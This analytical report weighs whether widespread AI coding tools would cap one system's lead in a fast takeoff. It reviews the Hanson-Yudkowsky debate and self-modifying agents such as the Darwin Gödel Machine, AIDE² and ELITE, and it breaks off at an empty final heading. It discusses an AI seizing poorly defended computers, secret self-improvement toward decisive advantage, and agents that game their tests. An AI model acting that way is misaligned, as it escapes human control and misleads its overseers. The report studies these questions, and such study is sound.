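# Whether widely available AI programming tools would limit one system's lead in a fast takeoff

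## The question, and the terms it needs

An AI programming tool is an AI system that writes, tests or speeds up software, alone or with people. Thousands of firms use such tools, and AI laboratories use them to help build better ones. Suppose one laboratory trains a system that is much better at programming than any other, and sets it to work on its own successor. The question is how far ahead that system can get when competing laboratories and ordinary firms have tools that are weaker but already strong.

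One answer is that the system would get very far ahead. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so its lead grows faster and faster until nobody can catch up. The other answer, which this report calls the diffusion argument, is that widely available programming tools would keep the lead small. By the time the strong system arrives, people have already used ordinary tools to make the easy improvements. The remaining improvements need more computing hardware than anyone can get quickly, and competitors soon copy whatever the leader finds. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated an early form of this argument in a series of blog posts in 2008, when nobody had such tools.

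### Takeoff, software and hardware

Both answers assume that AI can speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than any human could. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

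The explosion would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is improved in a lasting way that also makes it better at producing the next improvement. Solving a hard problem by thinking for longer does not count, because nothing carries over to the next problem. Finding a way to run at half the cost is a lasting gain, and it helps produce further improvements if the laboratory then runs twice as many copies of the system on research. "Self" is a loose term here, since the system usually helps to train a successor, and people may do part of the work.

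A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it is fast if it takes months or less. Other writers define the terms differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That definition comes from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff. By Christiano's measure, a transformation of the whole economy within a decade could still count as slow.

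Economic output also lags behind AI capability. Yudkowsky's example is the self-driving car, which may wait for government approval while the research behind it advances rapidly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate disagreements, and uses "diffusion" for the economic one. In the diffusion argument, however, the word means the spread of capability from one developer to another.

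AI can improve through hardware progress, which gives developers more or better compute, or through software progress, which lets them do more with the compute they have. Compute is the computing hardware, and time on it, that developers use to train and run models and test research ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count data, algorithms, code and research processes as software. Software also includes the scaffold, the ordinary code (prompts, memory, tools, control flow) that turns a model into an agent.

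Software and hardware improvements differ here in how long they take to have an effect. A laboratory can use better software almost at once, but it has to wait for factories to produce more hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hardware improvement. When AI designs better chips, factories need many months to adopt the design and make enough of them. When AI and robots build more chip factories, the delay is years. The main delay for software is training a new model, which by their account takes about three months, though changing an existing model is much faster when that is enough.

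Slack is the improvement that better software could still get from existing hardware. If somebody finds a training method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, there was at least tenfold slack before the discovery.

### Speed, locality and power

The slang word for the most dramatic kind of takeoff is "foom". The economist Robin Hanson describes it in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* as a local explosion in which a single small system quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. That description includes claims about speed (how fast AI improves), locality (whether one system or project outgrows the rest) and power (whether the leader can dominate the others). Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

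How fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from who controls the outcome. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* connects the two in its summary of the stakes, where a fast takeoff gives complete control to whoever has the first such AI, and a slow one leaves the outcome mostly to competition among many actors. This may be right, but it needs a further argument about why rivals would not speed up too.

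A simple equation shows what that argument has to establish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, contains a model of a leader with capability F and a follower with capability F_B. The follower improves in two ways:

rate of change of F_B = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The last term is diffusion: each month, knowledge from the leader closes a fraction δ of the gap. In the paper, research speeds change over time. Hold them constant for simplicity, and the gap settles at the point where diffusion closes as much as the leader's faster research opens:

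gap = (leader's research speed − follower's research speed) / δ

The gap depends on the difference between the two research speeds. How fast the leader moves, taken alone, does not fix it.

Capability here is counted in doublings. Suppose the leader's research yields 5 doublings a month, the follower's yields 4.9, and a tenth of the gap between them closes each month. Both improve about a thousandfold every two months, yet the leader stays only one doubling ahead, so the takeoff is fast and shared. A takeoff can also be slow and local. Suppose the leader and its rival start level, the leader doubles its capability once a year, the rival's research yields a doubling every two years, and a twentieth of the gap closes each year. Neither side's progress looks like an explosion, but after twenty years the leader is about eighty times as capable as its rival.

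The two cases also differ in lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability lead is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at one moment. In the fast case a twofold lead goes with a lag of about six days, and in the slow case an eightyfold lead goes with a lag of roughly seven and a half years. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a similar pair of terms, the capability gap and the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead.

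A local takeoff can happen even if the leader does less research than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines projects that each produce innovations and choose whether to publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use its own secrets plus whatever anyone has published. Suppose one project finds eleven innovations a year, nine others find ten each, and all ten keep half of their innovations secret. The nine together find ninety, but the leader still gains half an innovation a year on each of them because they do not pool their secrets.

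Half an innovation a year is not enough to dominate. The gap becomes large only if innovations also speed up the search for further innovations. Kokotajlo leaves this effect out of the toy model but argues that it would widen the gap quickly. He put the chance that one project could come to dominate in a gradual takeoff at 30 percent or more. His argument depends mostly on secrecy. In a later reconsideration, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he argues that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from an entire economy, while spies in an AI takeoff would have only a few years, or months, to steal from one corporation.

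A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion is likely, but leaves open whether the leader would dominate. To dominate, somebody has to stay in control of the most powerful systems, and an explosion makes it more likely that nobody does. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman systems may have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators before they speed up technology much. But they also warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

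Whether a takeoff is local also depends on whether we are comparing countries, laboratories or single systems. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* mainly considers a country, or a coalition that keeps AI chips away from its rivals, and covers a single company only in a short appendix. If twenty laboratories in one country share everything they find and nobody abroad can follow, the takeoff is local to that country but shared among its laboratories. The diffusion argument concerns the narrower case of one system and the project that runs it.

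### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Availability: good AI programming tools are in wide use before the strong system appears.
2. Little slack: people have already used those tools to make most of the easy gains in software.
3. Hardware limit: further gains need compute that nobody can get quickly.
4. Quick spread: what the leader finds reaches others soon.

The conclusion is that no one system's capability lead grows large, even if AI as a whole is improving fast.

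The availability premise draws on Christiano's idea that some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. The reply is fair, so the premise has to include a duration. The tools must be available long enough for people to make the improvements that the tools allow.

Little slack also includes a claim about incentives. AI companies care a lot about making their systems useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, Christiano expects somebody to make it. The weak point is that what counts as "easy" depends on the programmer's ability. A change that no present tool can find might be easy for a much better programmer, in which case years of searching with weaker tools would have missed it. So wide use of good tools does not by itself establish little slack. The remaining gains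 must also be small, or hard for the stronger system as well.

The hardware limit has two forms. In one, better AI requires larger training runs or more copies, and therefore more chips. In the other, testing each research idea before building on it takes compute. This second form could slow the leader even where plenty of slack remains.

Quick spread can happen through published papers, departing staff or theft. It can also happen through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader can close some of these channels, but according to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a project that does not sell its innovations loses income and may fall behind projects that do. For the argument to work, "soon" in this premise has to mean soon relative to the leader's own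 rate of improvement. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that leaks, spying and ordinary learning happen at a human pace, and would not become a hundred times faster because one country had begun to progress at a hundred times the normal speed.

### How the premises support the conclusion

The argument does not need all four premises at once, because two separate routes lead to the conclusion.

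Little slack and the hardware limit together cap the leader's advantage. Suppose better software could make existing chips at most four times as productive, no new chips arrive for a year, and all competitors start with equally good software and equal compute. A leader that finds every remaining gain and keeps it secret then ends the year at most four times ahead, even if its rivals find nothing. So even if quick spread fails completely, the lead stays modest, at least until new hardware arrives. This argument needs both premises, because a leader with little slack could still pull far ahead if it could quickly buy a lot more compute.

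Quick spread can limit the lead without a ceiling on improvement. Suppose the slack is a thousandfold, but rivals copy each doubling before the leader has finished the next. The leader is then never more than about twofold ahead, however much everyone improves. Little slack and the hardware limit can both be false here. The result is a very fast takeoff that many developers share, which may be alarming for other reasons but is not a local takeoff.

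Wide availability of AI programming tools supports both routes, though neither strictly requires it. Human programmers could have used up the slack without AI, and papers and job changes could spread discoveries to rivals who lack good tools. But it is hard to see the other premises holding in a fast takeoff unless the tools are widely available, because rivals who had to reconstruct the leader's work by hand would probably be too slow.

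The hardware limit restrains followers as well as the leader, because followers may learn exactly how a new method works but lack the chips to use it. If a project starts with ten times its rivals' compute, neither the hardware limit nor copied software removes that advantage. The argument is therefore strongest when several competitors have similar amounts of compute.

The conclusion loses its support if the assumption of quick spread fails along with the assumption of either little slack or a hardware limit. The leader then has room to improve, and its rivals cannot follow in time. Partial failures can combine to the same effect. The more slack remains and the faster the leader can exploit it, the quicker the spread must be to keep the lead small.

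## Tools that improve tools: Hanson's imaginary company and Engelbart's laboratory

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued over local takeoff. Hanson opened in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve very quickly while letting almost nothing spread to anyone else.

The plan depends on tools that "aid" one another. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool aids another when people use the first while improving the second. For example, programmers use a testing program to find faults in a compiler, which turns source code into a running program, and they use the compiler to build a faster testing program. Because each aids the other, improving one can later lead to further improvements in it.

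How far the loop goes depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. If a 10 percent gain leads to a further 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total levels off at a little over 20 percent, but if every 10 percent gain leads to another 10 percent, the gains never die out. Hanson thinks that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

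UberTool's managers believe they have found a set of tools that could produce such a burst. They would spend millions on the effort, sell a few minor patents, and use the main improvements only to make their own tool developers more productive. They would operate in secret until their costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

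The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to help people think, which included helping them build better computer tools. He then led a skilled team for many years to carry it out. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had about as good an opening as any UberTool could hope for.

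Engelbart's team displaced almost nobody, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. According to Hanson, their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that seeing modern software by travelling forward in time would have made much difference to Engelbart. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

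This is a single case, which Hanson tells briefly and partly from Wikipedia. The team also lost its funding, so it is hard to say how far it would have got with more money. Engelbart showed his inventions to the public, so we can't learn from his case whether secrecy would have worked. The case does suggest that a team can be years ahead with a promising set of tools and still not build a lead that others can't close.

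### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, but for a different reason. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* he argues that the tools left their designers' minds unchanged. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the labour of writing is finding good sentences and good arguments, which happens unseen in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated the share of labour spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent.

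Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10 percent more productive. Yudkowsky answered that the thing to measure was whether a gain produces more gains, not office productivity. A compiler run on its own source code may become 50 percent faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements. He calls the ratio of each round of gains to the previous round *k*, after the number in nuclear physics that determines whether a chain reaction grows. In the example of the compiler and the testing program, each gain is half the size of the one before, so *k* is one half.

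Yudkowsky gives figures that illustrate how little a weak loop adds. If a 50 percent boost to a team's productivity leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent, the team ends up about two thirds more productive. That gain will not be enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

A firm also gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive speeds up its total progress by half a percent. Engelbart's team had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and better software in the laboratory improved neither. A firm in that position stays close to the rest of the world whether it keeps the tool for a small private boost or sells it and gives everyone the same boost.

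So Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept the diffusion argument's conclusion for ordinary tools. But Yudkowsky makes an exception for a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world now does.

*Recursive Self-Improvement* explains the exception. Evolution built the human brain, and the brain produced science and technology, but so far nobody has used that knowledge to redesign the brain. Someone could ask an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses. If it succeeds, it can install the new method and start on the next problem with a better mind.

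Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays 10 dollars a year gives its owner 30 dollars after three years if the owner spends each payment, so the total grows in a straight line:

y = m × t

If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there, and growth becomes exponential:

dy/dt = m × y, which gives y = e^(m × t) when y starts at 1

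Yudkowsky doesn't think solving such an equation can describe a self-improving AI, but he uses it to show why past trends may not continue once the results of research are used to improve the researcher. This feedback loop could also produce almost no progress. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, modified some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stalled. Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to stall or to produce explosive improvement over weeks or hours, because steady progress at a human pace would need returns that diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

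Hanson replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new channels for growth, and that the issue was how similar those cases are to this one. He accepts that growth could become rapid, but rejects the claim that one project would achieve this alone. The critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the world economy to go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster.

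Even if Yudkowsky is right about the loop, any project with a good enough AI could run it. He points out that the first cascade can't pass through human brains, because nobody can rewrite them. That explains why people would fall behind, but not why rival projects would, since their AIs are as easy to rewrite as the leader's.

### Whether AI programming tools are different

Hanson's explanation, that the small team lacked the thousands of small insights a large community produces, applies only partly to AI programming tools. A laboratory that can run a hundred thousand copies of a good programming system is no longer small in that sense, and it could use them to find thousands of small improvements without telling anybody.

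A community provides more than labour, though, because its members use a tool in ways its designers never thought of and report how it failed. Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. This matters a lot for software meant for hospitals or factories, but less for software the laboratory uses in its own AI research, where it can watch every failure. The tools therefore help more with improving AI than with UberTool's larger aim of entering most industries.

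Part of Yudkowsky's reply also doesn't apply to AI programming tools, because such a tool can write the code that trains its successor, whereas Engelbart's mouse didn't change its user's brain. But the arithmetic in his reply still applies. If writing code is a fifth of the work of AI research, a tool that makes coding instantaneous speeds up the whole by only a quarter. The remaining work is deciding what to try, running experiments and making sense of the results. To speed up research further, the tool has to do that work too, and it is then close to being the artificial researcher in Yudkowsky's exception.

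A leading AI laboratory also relies on progress made elsewhere, though it probably makes far more than 1 percent of the progress it uses. If it makes 30 percent, doubling the productivity of its own research speeds up its total progress by 30 percent. To pull far ahead, it would have to make most of the progress it uses.

The diffusion argument concerns a different situation from both the Engelbart case and Yudkowsky's exception. Engelbart's rivals had no comparable tools, and he still did not outpace them. Yudkowsky's exception compares an artificial mind with a world whose research depends on human brains. If AI programming tools are widely used, the rest of the world also has artificial researchers that are only slightly worse than the leader's. The leader's advantage is then the difference between its AI and its rivals' AI, which may be much smaller than the difference between its AI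 and a person.

### What lets one competitor outrun the others

In the post *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson imagines several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and asks what determines how much better the best one will be than the others. He lists fifteen factors, and Yudkowsky adds several more. Eight of them matter most here, and the last two in the "widens" group are Yudkowsky's.

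| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Competitors have unequal resources | Widens |
| Cumulative advantage | Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens |
| Recursivity | A competitor's output quickly becomes an input to its own work | Widens |
| Rivalness | One competitor's use of something keeps it from the others | Widens |
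| Information leaks | Competitors learn about each other's work | Narrows |
| Shared standards | Similar designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrows |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from each other, so suppliers share the winner's gains | Narrows |

Wide availability of programming tools makes access to those tools more equal, but not access to compute, money or data. It may also bring in more competitors, which Hanson expects to shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up while increasing its margin over the average firm.

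Copying lets any number of firms use a good design at once, but hardware is rival, meaning that two firms can't use the same chip at the same time. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. He counted such hardware among the reasons to expect a fast takeoff.

The leader's choices affect how much it and other companies depend on each other. A laboratory that sells access to its best system makes its customers more productive, and some of those customers may be competitors. UberTool avoids this by selling almost nothing, but then it has to find money elsewhere and still buy its hardware from outside.

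Yudkowsky and Hanson differ most over cumulative advantage and recursivity. Yudkowsky thinks they explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was unsure what "recursivity" meant, and he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to think they would, since a better AI can be a better AI researcher. But recursivity helps every competitor whose AI can do research. It widens the leader's margin only if the head start makes the leader's research faster than theirs and if leaks do not cancel the difference.

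Hanson's later writing on local takeoff mostly concerns lumpy design. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's book on what a typical local explosion would need. A small team with tiny resources must find a powerful set of innovations in AI architecture and keep it secret for long enough. Within days to months, its AI must become better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of innovation and theft.

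Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this. Several concern brains and human research, but others are directly about AI. He says that in sixty years of work, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. A reader commented that Hanson states his claims more strongly than the works he cites support, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson's argument against the lone team also applies less to a large company with a big share of the world's AI chips, because it does not need to start from tiny resources.

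In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson offers evidence that innovation rarely comes in large lumps. The most cited academic papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is similar across fields. In a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, the biggest jumps account for a small part of the overall improvement. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thinks it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He adds that big insights usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths out progress.

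This is decent evidence against a single discovery that changes everything, but weaker evidence against a local takeoff. Small insights keep competitors close together when many separate groups find them. If one laboratory's AI finds a thousand small improvements in a month and the laboratory keeps them secret, its lead could grow as much as it would from one great discovery.

Hanson makes the argument more briefly in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He says that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so a technology with all three properties should be rarer still. That is a fair starting point, but the properties could be less independent for AI that does AI research. Such AI is broadly useful almost by definition, and if it works fast enough, even months of secrecy would matter.

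### Whether AI projects trade and copy parts

Leaks narrow a lead only if competitors can use what leaks. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that they mostly could not. He was responding to the scenario he took Hanson to favour, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy takes off together.

He doubted that there would be many separate specialists. Human abilities rely on much of the same machinery, so an AI that could do biology research as well as a person could probably learn many other jobs. An economy of narrow experts seemed to him as odd as one that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

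He also thought that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple may each form a concept of it, but each stores the concept in its own way, so they in effect think in different languages. Even two copies of the same program would have this problem if they had learned separately, and it would be much worse for AIs with different designs. In 2008 the projects that aimed at general AI had almost nothing in common. Programmers could share raw data, such as records of chess games, but they rarely bought ready-made knowledge to add to a new system.

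Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to stop improvements in source code from spreading. An AI can change its own code more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI built differently. AIs skilled enough to adapt it would already understand AI theory, and he thought a takeoff should have begun by then. Improvements, and the further improvements that built on them, would therefore tend to stay where they were made.

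Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and most of these variants disappeared. Once designs converge, competitors concentrate on small variations and can use each other's improvements. Those who keep unusual designs usually become marginal. He expected commercial AI to follow the same pattern, because companies try harder than academic visionaries to match standards and share sources.

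He also expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge, which few projects would want to rebuild from nothing. His example was Cyc, Lenat's later project, whose staff entered facts about the world by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because he believed the program did not understand the words in its entries.

### Which predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, scores the predictions that Yudkowsky and Hanson made in passing. The reviewer asked whose followers would have been less surprised by later events, and gave Hanson a slight overall advantage on a small sample.

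Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Modern AI systems work without its database and do far more than it can. He also better predicted which kind of machine intelligence would come first. He expected AI designed by humans, while Hanson thought a human brain scanned and run on a computer was slightly more likely. The reviewer gave this little weight because both had been very unsure about dates.

The reviewer judged that Hanson won the dispute over sharing. Most developers had come to use neural networks, mostly transformers. An improvement to transformers can help with language, speech and images, and projects can build on each other's published work. Hanson also did better on compute, which had mattered much more to progress than Yudkowsky expected.

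Some commenters disagreed about sharing. One thought it nearly impossible for two language models to improve each other by exchanging their internal representations, and another observed that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little. Others pointed to distillation, methods for connecting separately trained networks, and averaging the parameters of two models. But averaging works only if the models began their training together, which rules out most pairs from different companies.

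Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by sharing. Yudkowsky's doubts are fairly well supported for learned knowledge passed directly from one AI to another, but not for methods that people copy between projects. The diffusion argument requires only that rivals can copy methods or use distillation. A rival that learns how the leader trained its system can train its own, even if it can't extract any concepts from the leader's model. That still takes compute and perhaps months of training.

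Most projects now use similar designs, so they can easily adopt a method once it becomes known, but a laboratory can still keep its methods secret. Similar designs also make it easier for the leader to use whatever its rivals publish.

The reviewer tended to side with Hanson that progress would come from many small insights rather than a few large ones, because large language models had improved through a steady run of refinements. But neither man had been clear about what he was predicting, and the reviewer thought Yudkowsky came closer if the dispute was about whether a fairly simple design could do many different things. A commenter similarly credited Yudkowsky with anticipating short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson with anticipating the importance of compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level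 AI was probably at least a century away. Today's AI companies resemble the projects he described in 2008 more than they resemble UberTool, since they sell their best tools and build on each other's methods. When the reviewer was writing, none of these companies had an AI that could do most of its own research, so Yudkowsky's exception remained untested.

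## What AI programming tools now do for AI research

AI programming tools can now rewrite parts of themselves, and at least one leading laboratory uses them heavily to build its next models. Whether that could give one system a large lead depends on what improves. People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three processes, only some of which an ordinary programmer can afford.

A tool can rewrite its own scaffold while the model inside it stays the same. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, so scaffold rewriting changes only Σ. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, anyone with access to a model can try rewriting it.

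A developer can also change θ by training the model further or training a new one. That usually takes much more compute and requires access to the parameters, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

A whole laboratory can also speed up without any program editing itself, when AI tools help its researchers get more done and build better models sooner. A fast takeoff would need this kind of speed-up, which is much harder to measure than performance on a programming test.

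### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that rewrites its own scaffold. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead.

The system starts from one simple coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can run commands and view or overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a version from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Another model reads the record of a task that this version failed and proposes one general improvement. The version then makes that change to its own code, and the system tests the new version. If the new version can still edit code,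 it joins the archive. Only about half of the new versions met this condition.

The best version solved 50 percent of its test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the original agent. The gain came from ordinary engineering. New versions could view selected lines and replace a single passage, whereas the original had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

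Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-editing helped by running a variant in which the original agent wrote every change. It reached 39 percent. This suggests that the improved versions were also better at making improvements, although a difference of 11 points on at most 200 tasks is not decisive. A variant without the archive, which always built on its latest version, reached only 23 percent because one bad edit made later improvements harder.

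The model and the rules for choosing versions and keeping the archive never changed. In principle, such an agent could rewrite the script that trains its own model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work because training is so expensive. Even without retraining the model, one run took about two weeks. The best version it produced roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed-source ones.

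A better scaffold can help some models much more than others. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the best evolved one. Zhang and colleagues also evolved a scaffold on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, testing each version with OpenAI's o3-mini. That scaffold raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by little more than one point.

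### An agent that improves a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a tool for AI research in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an agent that improves other programs. The agent might, for example, edit a training script until the trained model scores as high as possible.

1. Propose: an outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and writes a change to the best one so far.
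2. Test: the new version works on a fixed set of AI research tasks, with the same dollar budget for each task as every other version. It can see a public score for each of its attempts.
3. Grade: the system scores the solutions on hidden data and takes the average.
4. Keep: if the grade is the highest so far, the new version replaces the previous best. Otherwise the previous best stays.
5. Use: the next round edits the winner.

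Because the budget is fixed, a version cannot win just by spending more. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that lost on the hidden data had beaten the previous best on the public score, so a system that trusted the public score might have kept them.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind the work, already had a commercial research agent that its engineers had developed over two years, and that agent scored 0.749. About three fifths of the rise therefore only matched what people had already built. The rest went beyond it, which is impressive for eight days of automatic work. Two more full runs kept two and four rewrites.

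The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt, and its prompts included the full history of attempts. The final version kept several approaches going and periodically took its best solution in a new direction. It also gave the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same money can buy more attempts.

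Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final version on four benchmarks they had not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the commercial agent on all four. On a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks the two were nearly tied, at 19.9 and 19.6 percent average improvement. The largest gain came on a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks, but that benchmark contained only one task.

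The final agent also gamed its tests less often. On a separate set of tasks, agents wrote fast low-level code for AI chips, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the measured speed-up also appeared in a real training program. For the starting agent, 55 percent of cases counted as gaming the test, compared with 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the commercial agent.

Much of AIDE² stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test, and the rule for keeping a version never changed. The outer agent, which did the editing, was Weco's commercial agent throughout the main run, so the system improved the agents it edited but not the editor. In that respect AIDE² is less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the discovered agents as the editor, but the comparison was inconclusive.

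On a benchmark of long optimisation problems from programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold and the same budget. So a competitor with a cheaper model can sometimes make up the difference with better ordinary code. But the stronger model also improves when its owner adopts the better scaffold, so this helps a rival only while the leader's scaffold is worse. On a second benchmark, of machine-learning competitions, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

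### The cost of checking

In AIDE², testing a change takes much more compute than proposing it. Every candidate must run through the whole set of tasks several times because results vary from run to run. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that automating this work moves part of the bottleneck from expert engineers to compute.

Ren and colleagues tried to skip most of the testing. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes at a time and makes each one in a separate copy of the same agent. It removes copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the code runs. A model then reads the remaining code, decides which changes work well together and combines them into a single new version. That version must pass stricter checks of the same kind, but ELITE keeps it without testing it on a programming task.

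The experiment compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores each version of an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages over three runs.

| System | Task tests during the run | Hours | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
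|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two older systems chose their versions using results on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that determine their final scores on that benchmark. Their gains almost disappear on the other two benchmarks, so much of what they found was probably specific to those 60 tasks. ELITE had no access to task results, and it improved on all three benchmarks. However, the tests used only small subsets of the benchmarks, and with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the older systems did make some gains on SWE-bench Verified.

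Without the basic checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7 percent. A single bad change can ruin a copy's performance. In the first round of one run that led to an accepted version, six of the seven copies solved between 77 and 83 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the other solved 3 percent.

Most of the gain in that run came quickly. The first version that ELITE kept raised the score from 60 to 81.7 percent, and everything after it added only another five points. ELITE also improved on a stronger starting point, raising the SWE-bench Pro score of Claude Opus 5.5 with an established open-source scaffold from 71.7 to 83.3 percent.

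Scaffold rewriting costs eight dollars a run, which almost anyone can afford. But these are programming tasks, which have short tests and clear right answers. To test a new way of training models, a laboratory has to do a training run. Reading the code may show that a training method will run, but is much less likely to show whether it will produce a better model.

### How much one laboratory has sped up

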